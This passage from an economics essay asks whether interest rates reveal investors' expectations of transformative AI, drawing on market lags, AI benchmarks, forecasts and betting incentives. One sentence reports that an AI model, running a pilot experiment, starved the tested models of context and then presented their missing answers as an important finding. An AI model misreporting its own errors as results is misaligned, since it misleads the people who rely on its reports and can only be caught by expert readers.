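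Two later studies look at fund managers. Linnainmaa and Moreira (2018) fitted a model to hedge fund data and estimated that the average manager gives up 1.46 percentage points of expected return a year to improve short-term results, even when the fund limits withdrawals in the best possible way. Huang and You (2026) propose that mutual funds that adopt AI tools pay more attention to short-term signals and less to long-term fundamentals. If they are right, funds' use of AI could be making markets worse at anticipating the effects of AI.

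The Treasury bond market is much bigger than the market for toy makers' shares, so more people have a reason to correct a mistake there. But births are among the most predictable things in economics. If investors overlook the future spending of children already born, they could easily overlook a technology whose arrival date experts dispute.

### How old is the evidence?

Chow and colleagues treat market efficiency as a question of speed, meaning how quickly information reaches prices. A simple formula shows what different speeds would imply for AI. Suppose that a piece of public evidence has the same chance of entering prices in every month that it hasn't done so already. If this takes L years on average, the chance that the evidence is still missing after t years is

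exp(−t/L)

ChatGPT came out about four years ago. If the average lag is three years, the chance that investors still haven't priced in what it revealed is exp(−4/3), or 26%. The table also gives the chance for more recent evidence and for an average lag of one month. Counted from the warnings, the lag was close to three years for housing and one month for COVID-19.

| Age of the evidence | Still missing if the average lag is one month | Still missing if the average lag is three years |
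|---|---|---|
| One month | 37% | 97% |
| One year | almost 0% | 72% |
| Four years | almost 0% | 26% |

The age of the evidence matters as much as the length of the lag. Someone who thinks ChatGPT's release already made short timelines likely has to explain why investors have ignored it for four years, which would be unusual even if markets were as slow as they were to react to housing risk. But someone who was convinced only last month can believe that markets are fairly quick and still expect yields not to have caught up.

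Evidence about AI has also kept arriving since 2022. If equal amounts had arrived every month, 55% of it would still be missing from prices today with a three-year lag, compared with 2% with a one-month lag. If the amount had instead doubled every year, more of the evidence would be recent, and those shares would be 71% and 6%.

The formula assumes a constant monthly chance, which is convenient but probably wrong. Prices of riskier mortgage bonds hardly moved for years and then fell within months. Dow and Gorton's model also implies that the chance increases as the event gets closer. For a distant event, the formula could therefore overestimate how quickly investors react at first and underestimate it near the end.

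### A slow market and a short-sighted market

Suppose that new evidence reveals when transformative AI will arrive, and that prices take exactly three years to reflect that evidence. If AI is two years away, it arrives before bond yields adjust. If it is thirty years away, yields reflect the evidence for the last twenty-seven of those years. If the lag instead varies around an average of three years, as in the formula, the chance that prices still don't reflect the evidence when AI arrives is 51% if AI is two years away, 19% if it is five, 4% if it is ten and almost zero if it is thirty. A lag like the one for housing is therefore a serious problem for anyone who uses interest rates to rule out transformative AI in 2028, but a minor one for the claim that rates contain information about the 2050s.

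The study of births suggests the opposite. If investors look only about five years ahead, no matter how old the evidence is, they already consider an event two years away, but prices won't reflect one thirty years away for another twenty-five years. Low rates would then be reasonable evidence against the shortest timelines, but almost no evidence about anything later than the early 2030s. Critics who argue that investors are slow are therefore attacking a different part of the interest-rate argument from those who argue that investors are short-sighted.

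Short-sightedness should also show up in shorter bonds. In the 2023 model of Chow and colleagues, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, or 6.7% a year, adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year real rate. If investors allow for that yearly chance only over the next five years and assume that AI will never arrive after that, the model adds only about 1.2 points, which is less than the rate has risen since 2022. So even if short-sighted investors took AI very seriously, the 30-year rate would look much as it does now.

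Even if investors looked only five years ahead, the ten-year rate should still rise by about three points by the same calculation, because five years is half of a ten-year bond's life. The actual ten-year real yield rose by less than one point, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.36% in July 2026, even if we attribute the whole rise to AI. So short-sightedness alone can't reconcile current yields with such a high chance of AI in the near future, and investors would also have to be wrong about the next five years.

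### Bond traders only need other investors to change their minds

Chow and colleagues point out that a trader who bets against 30-year bonds doesn't have to wait for AI to arrive, because the bet pays when the market updates its beliefs. Their example is a fund that holds inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years. If long-term real rates rise by three percentage points, the duration rule implies that the fund's price falls by 60%. The rule overstates the fall when rates rise this much, and a more exact figure is about 45%, which would still be an excellent result for someone who had bet against the fund.

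If the average lag is three years, the chance that prices will catch up within the next year is 1 − exp(−1/3), or 28%. A trader who can hold the position for only that year should expect to gain about 0.28 × 45%, or 13%, before costs. Even with an average lag of ten years, the expected gain is about 4%. Traders who trusted these numbers would have a good reason to bet now, and if many did, the lag would be much shorter. It is more likely that few traders expect a three-point rise at all than that short horizons keep them from betting on one.

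Investors who expect a distant event still have to guess when others will come to expect it too. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, show that rational traders may delay correcting a wrong price when they don't know when others will act, because holding the position in the meantime costs money. In a model by Jann (2015), informed traders who are judged on short-term results stay out of the market unless they expect prices to correct soon. Prices can then fail to reflect information for a long time and adjust all at once, so a long period of little movement in yields doesn't show that a large move is far off.

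Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around model releases, which suggests that long-term bonds can react to AI within a trader's horizon. Anyone betting on higher rates would have lost money from those falls. With a duration of 20 years, a fall of ten basis points costs that trader about 2%.

According to Chow and colleagues, even the most patient trader would never profit from the bet if AI killed everyone too suddenly for investors to react. They stress that this would require both an extremely fast takeoff and investors failing to notice anything beforehand.

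## What evidence ended the earlier lags, and does AI have an equivalent?

Investors who had dismissed COVID-19 changed their minds over a weekend in February 2020, when Italy reported its first deaths. Those who had dismissed housing risk began to change theirs in early 2007, as more subprime borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. In both cases, they changed their minds because of figures that were easy to check and clearly linked to losses. Many figures on AI are easy to check, and a few bear directly on economic growth, but so far hardly any meet both conditions.

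### Deaths in Italy and missed mortgage payments

By late February 2020, health authorities had been publishing daily case counts for about a month, though countries that tested few people found few cases. Hospital admissions and deaths were harder to miss, many governments reported them separately, and none had much reason to exaggerate. But the location of the cases mattered more than their number, because Italy's outbreak showed that a rich country could fail to contain the virus, and the lockdown there was itself an economic loss.

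The companies that collected payments on each mortgage pool reported monthly how many borrowers were late, how many homes were in foreclosure and how much the pool had lost. These figures determined what each bond paid, so investors could use them to calculate the bond's losses with simple arithmetic. In the 2006 Morgan Stanley deal, the BBB- bond became worthless once the pool lost 3.8%. If borrowers defaulted on 10% of the loans and lenders recovered 60% of what was owed on them, the pool lost 10% × 40%, or 4%, which was enough to wipe out the bond.

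Investors had received the same monthly reports throughout the boom, but the reports became alarming only after house prices began to fall. Even then, their meaning was open to some dispute, and JPMorgan's analysts stayed optimistic for months.

Each lag ended when evidence contradicted the belief that had kept investors calm. Investors had believed that rich countries would contain COVID-19, and that house prices would not fall nationwide. Investors who are calm about transformative AI may well agree that the technology is impressive, but they doubt that it will make a large economy grow by 30% a year, or kill everyone. Evidence that AI is impressive does little to remove that doubt.

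### Benchmarks and proofs

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, are the most abundant evidence on AI progress. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system works out unfamiliar games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra.

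Few people dispute that AI does extremely well on these tests, but they disagree about what the scores mean for the economy. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Many benchmarks compare new models with older ones rather than with people, most contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

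AI has also helped solve long-standing mathematical problems. Once a computer has checked every step of a proof, the proof is beyond dispute, so in one respect this is better evidence than any case count. But mathematics is an unusual kind of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Most jobs involve a lot of open-ended work. People who expect rapid change can answer that mathematics matters because AI research is also technical work, and that automating AI research would later lead to the other abilities. But people disagree about how much of AI research a computer can grade.

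### Does AI do the work people are paid for?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to address the economic question more directly by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

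Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. An investor reading that report would have needed to know the subject well to spot the mistake.

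In the next round, published in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap that doesn't appear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the two roughly tie. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, and if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in a few weeks. The tasks come from one small research organisation, so they can't show how AI would do in a hospital or a bank.

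The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, with 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and the main score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The highest score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, published in the summer of 2026.

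Extrapolation predicts a rapid rise here, as it did with early COVID-19 cases. The best agent went from one success for every 39 failures to one for every 5.2, so its odds of success improved about 7.5 times. If the odds improve by the same factor every eight months, the success rate will be 59% by spring 2027 and 92% by the end of that year. These figures rest on only two data points. Sceptics can argue that the remaining projects are harder, though optimists can reply that people said this about every benchmark that AI has since completed.

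### Revenue and growth

Revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score, because customers have paid for the product. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted revenue in August as one way to forecast when AI will replace human programmers. They had previously relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. They now see "huge weaknesses" in that method, partly because nobody knows what length would be enough. So even forecasters who expect transformative AI soon have had trouble choosing a measure of how close it is.

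In the Mercatus Center interview of March 2026, Halperin said that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in a year. That rate can't last long, because a company with $10 billion in revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, after four years of it. Fast revenue growth is therefore a sign of a successful product, whether or not the economy is about to transform. It will become better evidence of a transformation only if it continues well past the point where other technology companies slowed.

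Halperin used the same reasoning to explain why Silicon Valley's expectations don't show up in interest rates. People in San Francisco are staking tens of billions of dollars and their careers on another industrial revolution arriving soon, but investors as a whole aren't very confident that it will. David Beckworth, the interviewer, suggested that either the AI investors would go bankrupt or growth would take off. Halperin disagreed, saying that AI companies could keep growing quickly and the economy could have a boom like the one in the late 1990s without coming anywhere near 30% growth in the next five years. Halperin does think such an acceleration is possible in the long run, perhaps twenty years from now, if AI automates nearly all human labour.

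This account fits the facts, but it assumes that markets predict the future well, which critics who cite COVID-19 and housing dispute. It also predates the strongest models of autumn 2026.

Economic growth would be the most convincing indicator. If the US economy grew by 10% in a year while not recovering from a recession, few people would still doubt that AI was transforming it. Halperin put current growth at 2% or 3%. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, however capable the models become. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think society could make the trials faster too.

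Ordinary growth may be less reassuring than it looks, though. If many tasks are close to the point where a model's work no longer needs checking, growth figures could look normal until shortly before they change, as mortgage defaults did. Suppose a model acceptably completes 65% of a task that takes a person ten hours. If checking the model's work takes two hours and redoing the rest takes 3.5, the person saves 4.5 hours. If the failed parts are the hard ones and take seven hours to redo, the person saves only one hour. Once the work is good enough not to need checking, the person saves all ten. Epoch has already partly automated one of its tasks, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

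### Is AI speeding up AI research?

People who expect transformative AI within a few years usually base that forecast on a feedback loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, and progress accelerates. An early sign of this loop would be a bit like an early COVID-19 case count, since a small number now could mean a huge one later.

Some experimental evidence suggests that newer models make researchers faster. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. The study randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two models on a single, clearly defined task, so it can't show how much faster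 AI makes a whole laboratory.

METR also estimates that Anthropic as a whole is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by 1.7 times (roughly 2^0.8). METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, which by the same formula would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

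Lifland and his coauthors belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They concluded that the model was wrong, but the estimate could instead be too high. Suppose METR's finding was five times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, that would raise the chance that the speed-up is real to only 17%. The finding would have to be more than 20 times as likely to raise that chance above 50%. The group also has several simple extrapolations that point to 2027 or 2028, but some of these use figures that Anthropic or its staff provide about themselves, so they are not fully independent of each other.

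Other tests have found AI less capable of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a new Epoch test. Kapoor and colleagues had experts review research papers produced by AI agents, and the experts clearly rejected them. These results are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI could make a laboratory much faster by writing its code while people still decide which experiments are worth running. But the results leave it unclear how soon AI could take over those decisions, and the whole forecast depends on that timing.

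Most of the evidence on how much AI is helping AI companies' researchers is inside a few companies, so investors can't check it themselves. If the Italian government had undercounted its COVID-19 cases in 2020, hospital deaths would have revealed the error, but nothing comparable would reveal that a company had overestimated how much AI was helping its researchers.

### How far apart are the forecasters?

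The November 2026 forecasts differ by more than a decade, even among people who follow AI closely. Their probabilities are only roughly comparable because they describe slightly different events. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an earlier interview on the same podcast with Christiano, an alignment researcher.

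| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Feedback loop produces AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

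The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Kapoor and colleagues give no date. They take the feedback loop seriously and differ from the others mainly in how quickly they think society could absorb the results.

Erdil doubts that better AI can keep speeding up research if computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, and that most weaknesses of current models would then disappear quickly. Nobody has yet run a fully automated laboratory, so past data cannot show who is right.

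The forecasts have also changed a lot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had reached about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but a pension fund manager could reasonably wait to see whether the next update reverses the change.

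People also draw different conclusions from their own use of AI. When Patel argued for superintelligence by 2030, a reader who uses AI at work every day objected that this was not at all what he was seeing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agrees, having argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities that people have. Bond traders use these models too, and many have probably drawn their conclusions from similar experience.

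### A longer lag or justified doubt?

Because the evidence is so disputed, investors may be right to give short timelines little weight. But bond yields imply more than ordinary uncertainty. The ten-year real yield rose 0.76 percentage points between the end of 2022 and July 2026. Under the 2023 model's rule that each 1% yearly chance of transformative AI raises real yields by about one point, that rise adds only about a 7% chance of transformative AI within ten years to whatever investors expected in 2022, even if AI caused all of it.

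Erdil is the sceptic in the debate with Kokotajlo, but he still gives a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. If that counted as transformative AI, a 20% chance of it would add at least 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year rate, almost three times the actual rise. So even an investor who is unsure which of them is right should want a higher yield than bonds have offered.

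Investors can get from 20% down to 7% if they think such an AI would have only about a one-in-three chance of bringing explosive growth or extinction within the decade. That view is reasonable and close to what Kapoor and colleagues believe, but it is quite specific, and there is no sign that most bond investors have thought about the question in these terms. They may have reached a similar price without considering it at all.

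If so, the lack of decisive evidence could make the lag longer than in either precedent. Test results are unlikely to persuade someone who doubts the economic effects, and growth figures may stay ordinary until AI can do whole jobs without supervision. How much this matters depends on how fast the change happens. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In that case, productivity and employment data would change over several years, and investors who waited for them would miss only part of the transition. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, however, the most persuasive data would arrive with very little time left to react.

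Part of the dispute could be settled fairly soon. The AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 a leading company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Such a company would probably stop hiring human researchers, and outsiders could see that without trusting anyone's estimate.

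## Is money worth anything to the investor who turns out to be right?

Some investors already believe that transformative AI is close, and their trades could push up bond yields before anyone else changes their mind. But they have little reason to trade unless they can use the winnings. People who bet against mortgages in 2007 or shares in early 2020 collected when credit was tight and shares were cheap, so a dollar was unusually useful to them. A dollar after a 30% fall in share prices is worth about 2.9 times as much as a dollar without one, according to the formula Jackwerth applied to the 2020 crash. A bet on transformative AI may instead pay when everybody is dead, or when the winner is already so rich that more money makes little difference.

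### A payment that nobody wants

In asset-pricing theory, the price of an asset today is

V = E[M × Y]

where Y is what the asset pays in a given outcome, M is how much people today value an extra dollar in that outcome, and E means the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call M the stochastic discount factor. It is high in a crash, when people are short of money. They normally assume that it is above zero in every outcome, because otherwise somebody could get a chance of a payment for free.

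Andrews and Farboodi point out that this assumption may fail for transformative AI. M would be zero after extinction, if people don't care about payments nobody will be alive to receive. It could also be zero in a world without scarcity, where everyone can consume as much as they like.

Suppose a contract pays $100 in ten years if AI has caused either of those outcomes, and nothing otherwise. It pays only when M is zero, so it is worthless today even to someone certain to win. An ordinary bond that pays $100 in ten years loses only part of its value. If there is a 30% chance that M will be zero by then, and nothing else changes, the bond loses 30% of its value and its yield rises by about 3.6 percentage points. Bond prices can therefore reflect the danger even though nobody can earn a useful reward for predicting it.

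### Why a believer might not bet

In April 2023, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this missing reward undermines the interest-rate argument. The critic accepts, for the sake of argument, that transformative AI means either extinction or explosive growth that most investors share in. The argument then goes like this:

1. Imagine a machine that takes $1 and later pays out $100, plus fair compensation for the wait. Patient investors would pay about $99 for it today, however long the wait.
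2. Now suppose that the machine pays out the day after transformative AI arrives. Its owner will then have no use for the money.
3. Anyone who might buy the machine the day before knows this, and so does anyone who might buy it earlier. It is therefore worthless today, except to someone who hopes to sell it to a greater fool.
4. A bet on higher interest rates has the same problem, unless other people push rates up well before AI arrives.
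5. A believer therefore does better to spend more now. But no individual can spend enough to move rates, which would take something like tens of millions of people.

The critic concludes that interest rates reflect the views of upper-middle-class consumers in the US and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

The first three steps support the interest-rate argument. If transformative AI is five years away, a 30-year bond will make most of its payments after the AI arrives. Nobody who believes this should want to own one, so if all investors believed it, the bond's price would fall sharply and its yield would be much higher. The objection must be that most investors don't believe it, and that those who do can't profit from the others' mistake.

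But believers who already own long bonds have a reason to sell even if they can't profit from being right. They can swap them for two-year bonds, which pay out while money is still useful, without spending more this year. Long-term rates therefore also depend on who owns long bonds, which the critic's poll of consumers leaves out. Many of the owners are pension funds, insurers and banks that need the bonds to meet future payments or regulations. A pension fund manager who thinks the world might end by 2045 still has to provide for pensions due after that. Once the believers have sold the long bonds they own, they can push yields up further only by betting on higher yields.

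Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that AI could cause extinction, raised a similar objection in the comments on *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. Someone who knew that the world would end in 2030 would be right to stop saving for retirement, but could make money from higher interest rates only if other investors reached the same conclusion in time. People could all agree that an asteroid was coming, but Yudkowsky doubts that they would agree about AI two years before it killed them. A professional trader who bet on this would die before being paid if the bet was right, and would be embarrassed and fired if it was wrong.

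Investment firms have little reason to study the question for their clients either. A reader of another Chow, Halperin and Mazlish piece, on share prices, notes that firms reward analysts for finding better investments. None pays an analyst to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings.

### Collecting before AI arrives

Chow and colleagues reply that the objection "proves too much", because any bet against a wrong price relies on the market correcting it later.

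The housing bets didn't depend entirely on other investors changing their minds. A credit default swap on a subprime bond paid out when the mortgages behind the bond went bad. Losses wiped out the BBB- bond in the 2006 Morgan Stanley deal in August 2008, so anyone who had bought a swap on it was owed money. A bet on higher interest rates has no comparable payout if AI kills everyone suddenly.

Explosive growth could make a bet on higher interest rates pay off. Under the Ramsey rule, rates would rise once people saw that they were getting richer quickly, and money would stay useful for some time after that. Suppose an investor's income grows by 30% a year along with the economy, and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion. A dollar is then still worth 77% of its original value after one year and 27% after five, and it takes almost 18 years to fall to 1%. Abundance is therefore a weak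 reason not to bet, unless the bet pays late in the boom.

Extinction is a stronger reason, but it may not come without warning. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that AI might first bring faster growth and new dangers, such as AI-enabled terrorism or war. Rates would probably rise then, and traders who had bet on the rise could take their profits. Another commenter suggested that AI might be ten years away and that the world might not realise this until one to three years beforehand. A defender of the post thought it would be odd to be confident that markets would react so late, since that would mean accountants losing their jobs while not even a small number of traders noticed.

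### What the same winnings are worth in different worlds

Economists often measure the value of money with logarithmic utility, ln(wealth), under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose an investor has wealth of 1 and a bet that pays another 1, which would double their wealth in a world like today's. The table shows how much utility the payment adds in four worlds.

| When the bet pays | Wealth without the bet | Wealth with the bet | Gain in utility |
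|---|---|---|---|
| After a crash that cuts the investor's other wealth by 30% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.89 |
| In a world like today's | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| After a boom that makes the investor 100 times richer | 100 | 101 | 0.01 |
| After extinction | none | none | 0 |

The payment is worth almost 90 times as much after the crash as after the boom. But if it arrives before the boom, the investor can put it into whatever else is about to grow a hundredfold and end up with 200 instead of 100, so the gain is again 0.69.

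To see how much the timing matters, take the worst case, in which money becomes worthless as soon as AI arrives. An investor is sure this will happen in ten years and plans to spend the same amount every year until then. They can stake a tenth of their wealth on the market repricing before AI arrives, at odds that are invented and generous. If the market reprices in time, they get the stake back plus an amount equal to their entire original wealth. Otherwise, they lose the stake.

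Suppose the market reprices two years before AI arrives. The investor has by then spent 10% less than planned for eight years, which costs 8 × 0.105, or 0.84. Spending in the last two years can rise to 6.4 times the original plan, which adds 2 × ln 6.4, or 3.71. The net gain is 2.87. If the market never reprices, the investor spends 10% less for all ten years and loses 1.05. The bet is therefore worth taking if the chance of repricing is above 1.05 / (1.05 + 2.87), or 27%. The same calculation for other dates gives these results:

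| When the market reprices, if it does | Chance of repricing that makes the bet worth taking |
|---|---|
| Immediately, ten years before AI arrives | 13% |
| Five years before | 17% |
| Two years before | 27% |
| One year before | 41% |
| Six months before | 65% |
| Three months before | Not worth taking even if certain |

A late reaction therefore weakens the case for the bet less than the critics suggest. Even if the market would reprice only a year before AI arrives, someone who thinks it is more likely than not to do so should take the bet. But if the winnings were only 45% of the investor's wealth, the chance needed to justify the bet would rise from 13% to 22% for immediate repricing, and from 41% to 54% for repricing a year ahead. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that other investors will hardly react before the end should not take the bet with either payoff.

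At least one prominent believer, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, has made such a bet. According to Chow and colleagues, he has written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds.

### Borrowing and spending now

Chow and colleagues also argue that investors who expect transformative AI can gain even if the market never corrects, by borrowing at today's low rates. The borrower gets the money while it is useful and may never have to repay it.

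How attractive borrowing is depends heavily on the borrower's beliefs. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and has no other reason to prefer money now, should accept a ten-year loan at any real interest rate below 7.2%, the rate at which the expected repayment equals the amount borrowed (0.5 × 1.072¹⁰ ≈ 1). At a 20% chance, the limit is only 2.3%. The US government was paying about that much on ten-year loans in July 2026, and private borrowers pay more, so borrowing makes sense for people who are very worried but not for someone with a 20% estimate.

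Large loans are also hard to get. Few lenders offer unsecured loans that aren't due for fifteen years. Mortgages and student loans come closest, but the borrower has to spend the money on a house or a degree.

The borrower must also have something worth spending the money on. One forum reader imagined that the Earth has a 50% chance of exploding tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she will hand over the day after tomorrow. On average she gets $1 million and gives up $750,000, so she seems to gain $250,000. But the deal looks bad because she has only a day to spend the money. If the world ends, the $1 million does her no good unless she has already enjoyed spending it, and if it doesn't end, she loses $500,000.

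Having several years to spend the money helps, but not by much. Another reader considered someone with $5 million to spend over 50 years, or $100,000 a year, who learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. Under logarithmic utility and a zero interest rate, the best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. This helps the person only as much as spending 3% more every year would, and interest on a loan could easily cancel the benefit. Many people who hold such a belief might reasonably not bother to change their spending.

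Donors may have a better use for the money. Chow and colleagues suggest that donors borrow to pay for AI safety work, which they would want to fund before transformative AI arrives.

If people did follow the reader's plan, a fairly small number of them could affect total saving. The critic puts annual saving at a quarter to a third of world output, or roughly $25 trillion to $33 trillion. Three to four million people could reduce that by 1% if each spent an extra $82,000 a year, as in the example. At an extra $10,000 each, it would take 25 to 33 million. The critic's estimate of tens of millions is therefore reasonable for ordinary savers but too high for rich ones. A 1% fall in saving might still not move rates much, because even a small rise in rates would encourage other people to save more.

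In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin qualified the argument about spending by saying that people who expect to die stop saving only if they don't want to leave money to anyone. Extinction would leave no heirs, so people who expect it should cut their saving by more than people who expect only their own early death, such as those in the studies of AIDS and Huntington's disease.

### If money keeps its value

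Money may stay useful after transformative AI arrives, and some believers seem to expect it to. According to Chow and colleagues, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son justified a $100 billion fund by predicting superintelligence by 2047, and the asset manager Cathie Wood has invested heavily on the expectation that general AI is 6 to 12 years away. Fund managers earn fees in the meantime, but their clients presumably expect to own something valuable at the end. Even the critic from April 2023 doubts that money would become useless, and assumes it would only to argue that the conclusion doesn't follow.

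In Maresca's 2025 model, wealthier households get more of the AI labour, so winnings that arrive in time would buy a larger share of what AI produces afterwards. A commenter on the forum post *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates* suggests that an extra dollar might be worth more after general AI than before it, if it buys extra years of life. Another reader replies that this depends on the price of those years, and on how much more a second extra century costs than the first.

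If money stays valuable, the bettor's winnings will be useful, but rates may not rise at all. Under the Ramsey rule, rates rise because people expect money to be worth less to them later, and people who expect it to stay valuable have less reason to stop saving. In the later Maresca model described on Marginal Revolution, the safe rate falls to near zero, so someone who bet on higher rates would lose money while still needing it. In the 2025 model, however, rates rise and the winnings stay useful.

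Chow and colleagues think inequality would dampen the rise in rates only somewhat, partly because the economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without broad benefits. A hedge fund trader who commented on their post disagrees and argues that rich people would push rates down by saving most of what they gain. If Chow and colleagues are right about broad benefits, rates are more likely to rise, but a bettor who collects late in the boom will hardly need the money.

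### How this differs from the two crises

Investors who were right about COVID-19 or housing could use their winnings, yet prices still adjusted late. If AI causes extinction with little warning, informed investors have much less incentive to correct prices, so the two crises understate how badly the bond market could misprice that risk. The crises are a better guide to an AI boom that builds over several years, because money would stay useful long enough to make a correct bet worthwhile.

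Believers in short AI timelines do have one reason to move prices that housing pessimists lacked. If they expect money to become worthless, they should sell long-term bonds and spend more, which pushes yields in the direction their forecast implies even if they place no bets. Someone who expected a housing crash in 2006 had good reason to do the opposite, saving more and holding safe government bonds. The believers' selling and spending could partly make up for their weaker incentive to bet, but only if they own a lot of bonds or do a large share of the world's saving.

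Whether the winnings would be useful matters little if hardly any investors expect transformative AI soon. Most of the lag in housing came from people who didn't expect prices to fall, and they had no reason to bet on a fall, however useful the winnings would have been. But where investors do expect transformative AI soon, low rates are better evidence against a coming boom than against sudden extinction. The 2023 model, however, gives nearly the same interest rate for both outcomes, because it assumes that everyone who sets prices already shares the same forecast.

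## What trades could carry the belief into prices?

In February 2020, anyone with a brokerage account could bet on a fall in US shares, whereas for most of the housing boom almost nobody could bet on a fall in house prices. If this difference explains why housing took much longer to reprice, it matters whether long-term Treasury bonds are more like shares or housing in this respect.

### Cheap protection in February 2020

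A trader who expected a crash could sell S&P 500 futures, which earn the seller money as the index falls, or buy options that pay out if the index ends below a chosen level. Options were cheap on 19 February, when the VIX implied a move of about 4% over the next month. An option that covers any fall costs 0.4 times the expected move by a standard approximation, or about $1.60 per $100 of shares. A month later the index was 32% lower, so such an option paid about 20 times its price.

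The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman did much better than that. The virus worried him so much that he considered selling his fund's whole portfolio, according to Bloomberg's *Coronavirus Had Ackman Consider Liquidating Portfolio*. Instead, he bought credit default swaps on indices of corporate bonds in February 2020, according to Business Insider's *Billionaire investor Bill Ackman denies sounding the coronavirus alarm to tank markets*. His firm, Pershing Square (2020), said in a letter to its investors that the swaps cost $27 million in premiums and commissions. It finished selling them on 23 March, the day US shares hit their low, and received $2.6 billion, about 96 times what it had paid.

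Ackman didn't need any company to default to make this money. When defaults start to look more likely, new buyers of protection have to pay a higher premium, so existing contracts at the old premium become more valuable. To use invented round numbers, suppose the premium is 0.5% a year, so $27 million pays for about a month of protection on $65 billion of bonds. If the premium for five years of protection then rises by 0.8 percentage points, the contracts gain about 5 × 0.8% × $65 billion, or $2.6 billion.

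The cost was low because Ackman had to wait only about a month. At the same rate, a year would have cost around $320 million, and after eight years the premiums would have used up the entire gain. He could also have lost money if the premium had fallen, but it was already close to a record low when Pershing Square bought.

People remember Ackman's bet because it worked, so it doesn't show how such bets usually turn out. But he was able to buy all that protection at close to the lowest price on record, and investors who were merely worried could sell their shares without using swaps or options. So a lack of instruments can't explain why the S&P 500 was at a record high in mid-February.

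### When pessimists can't sell

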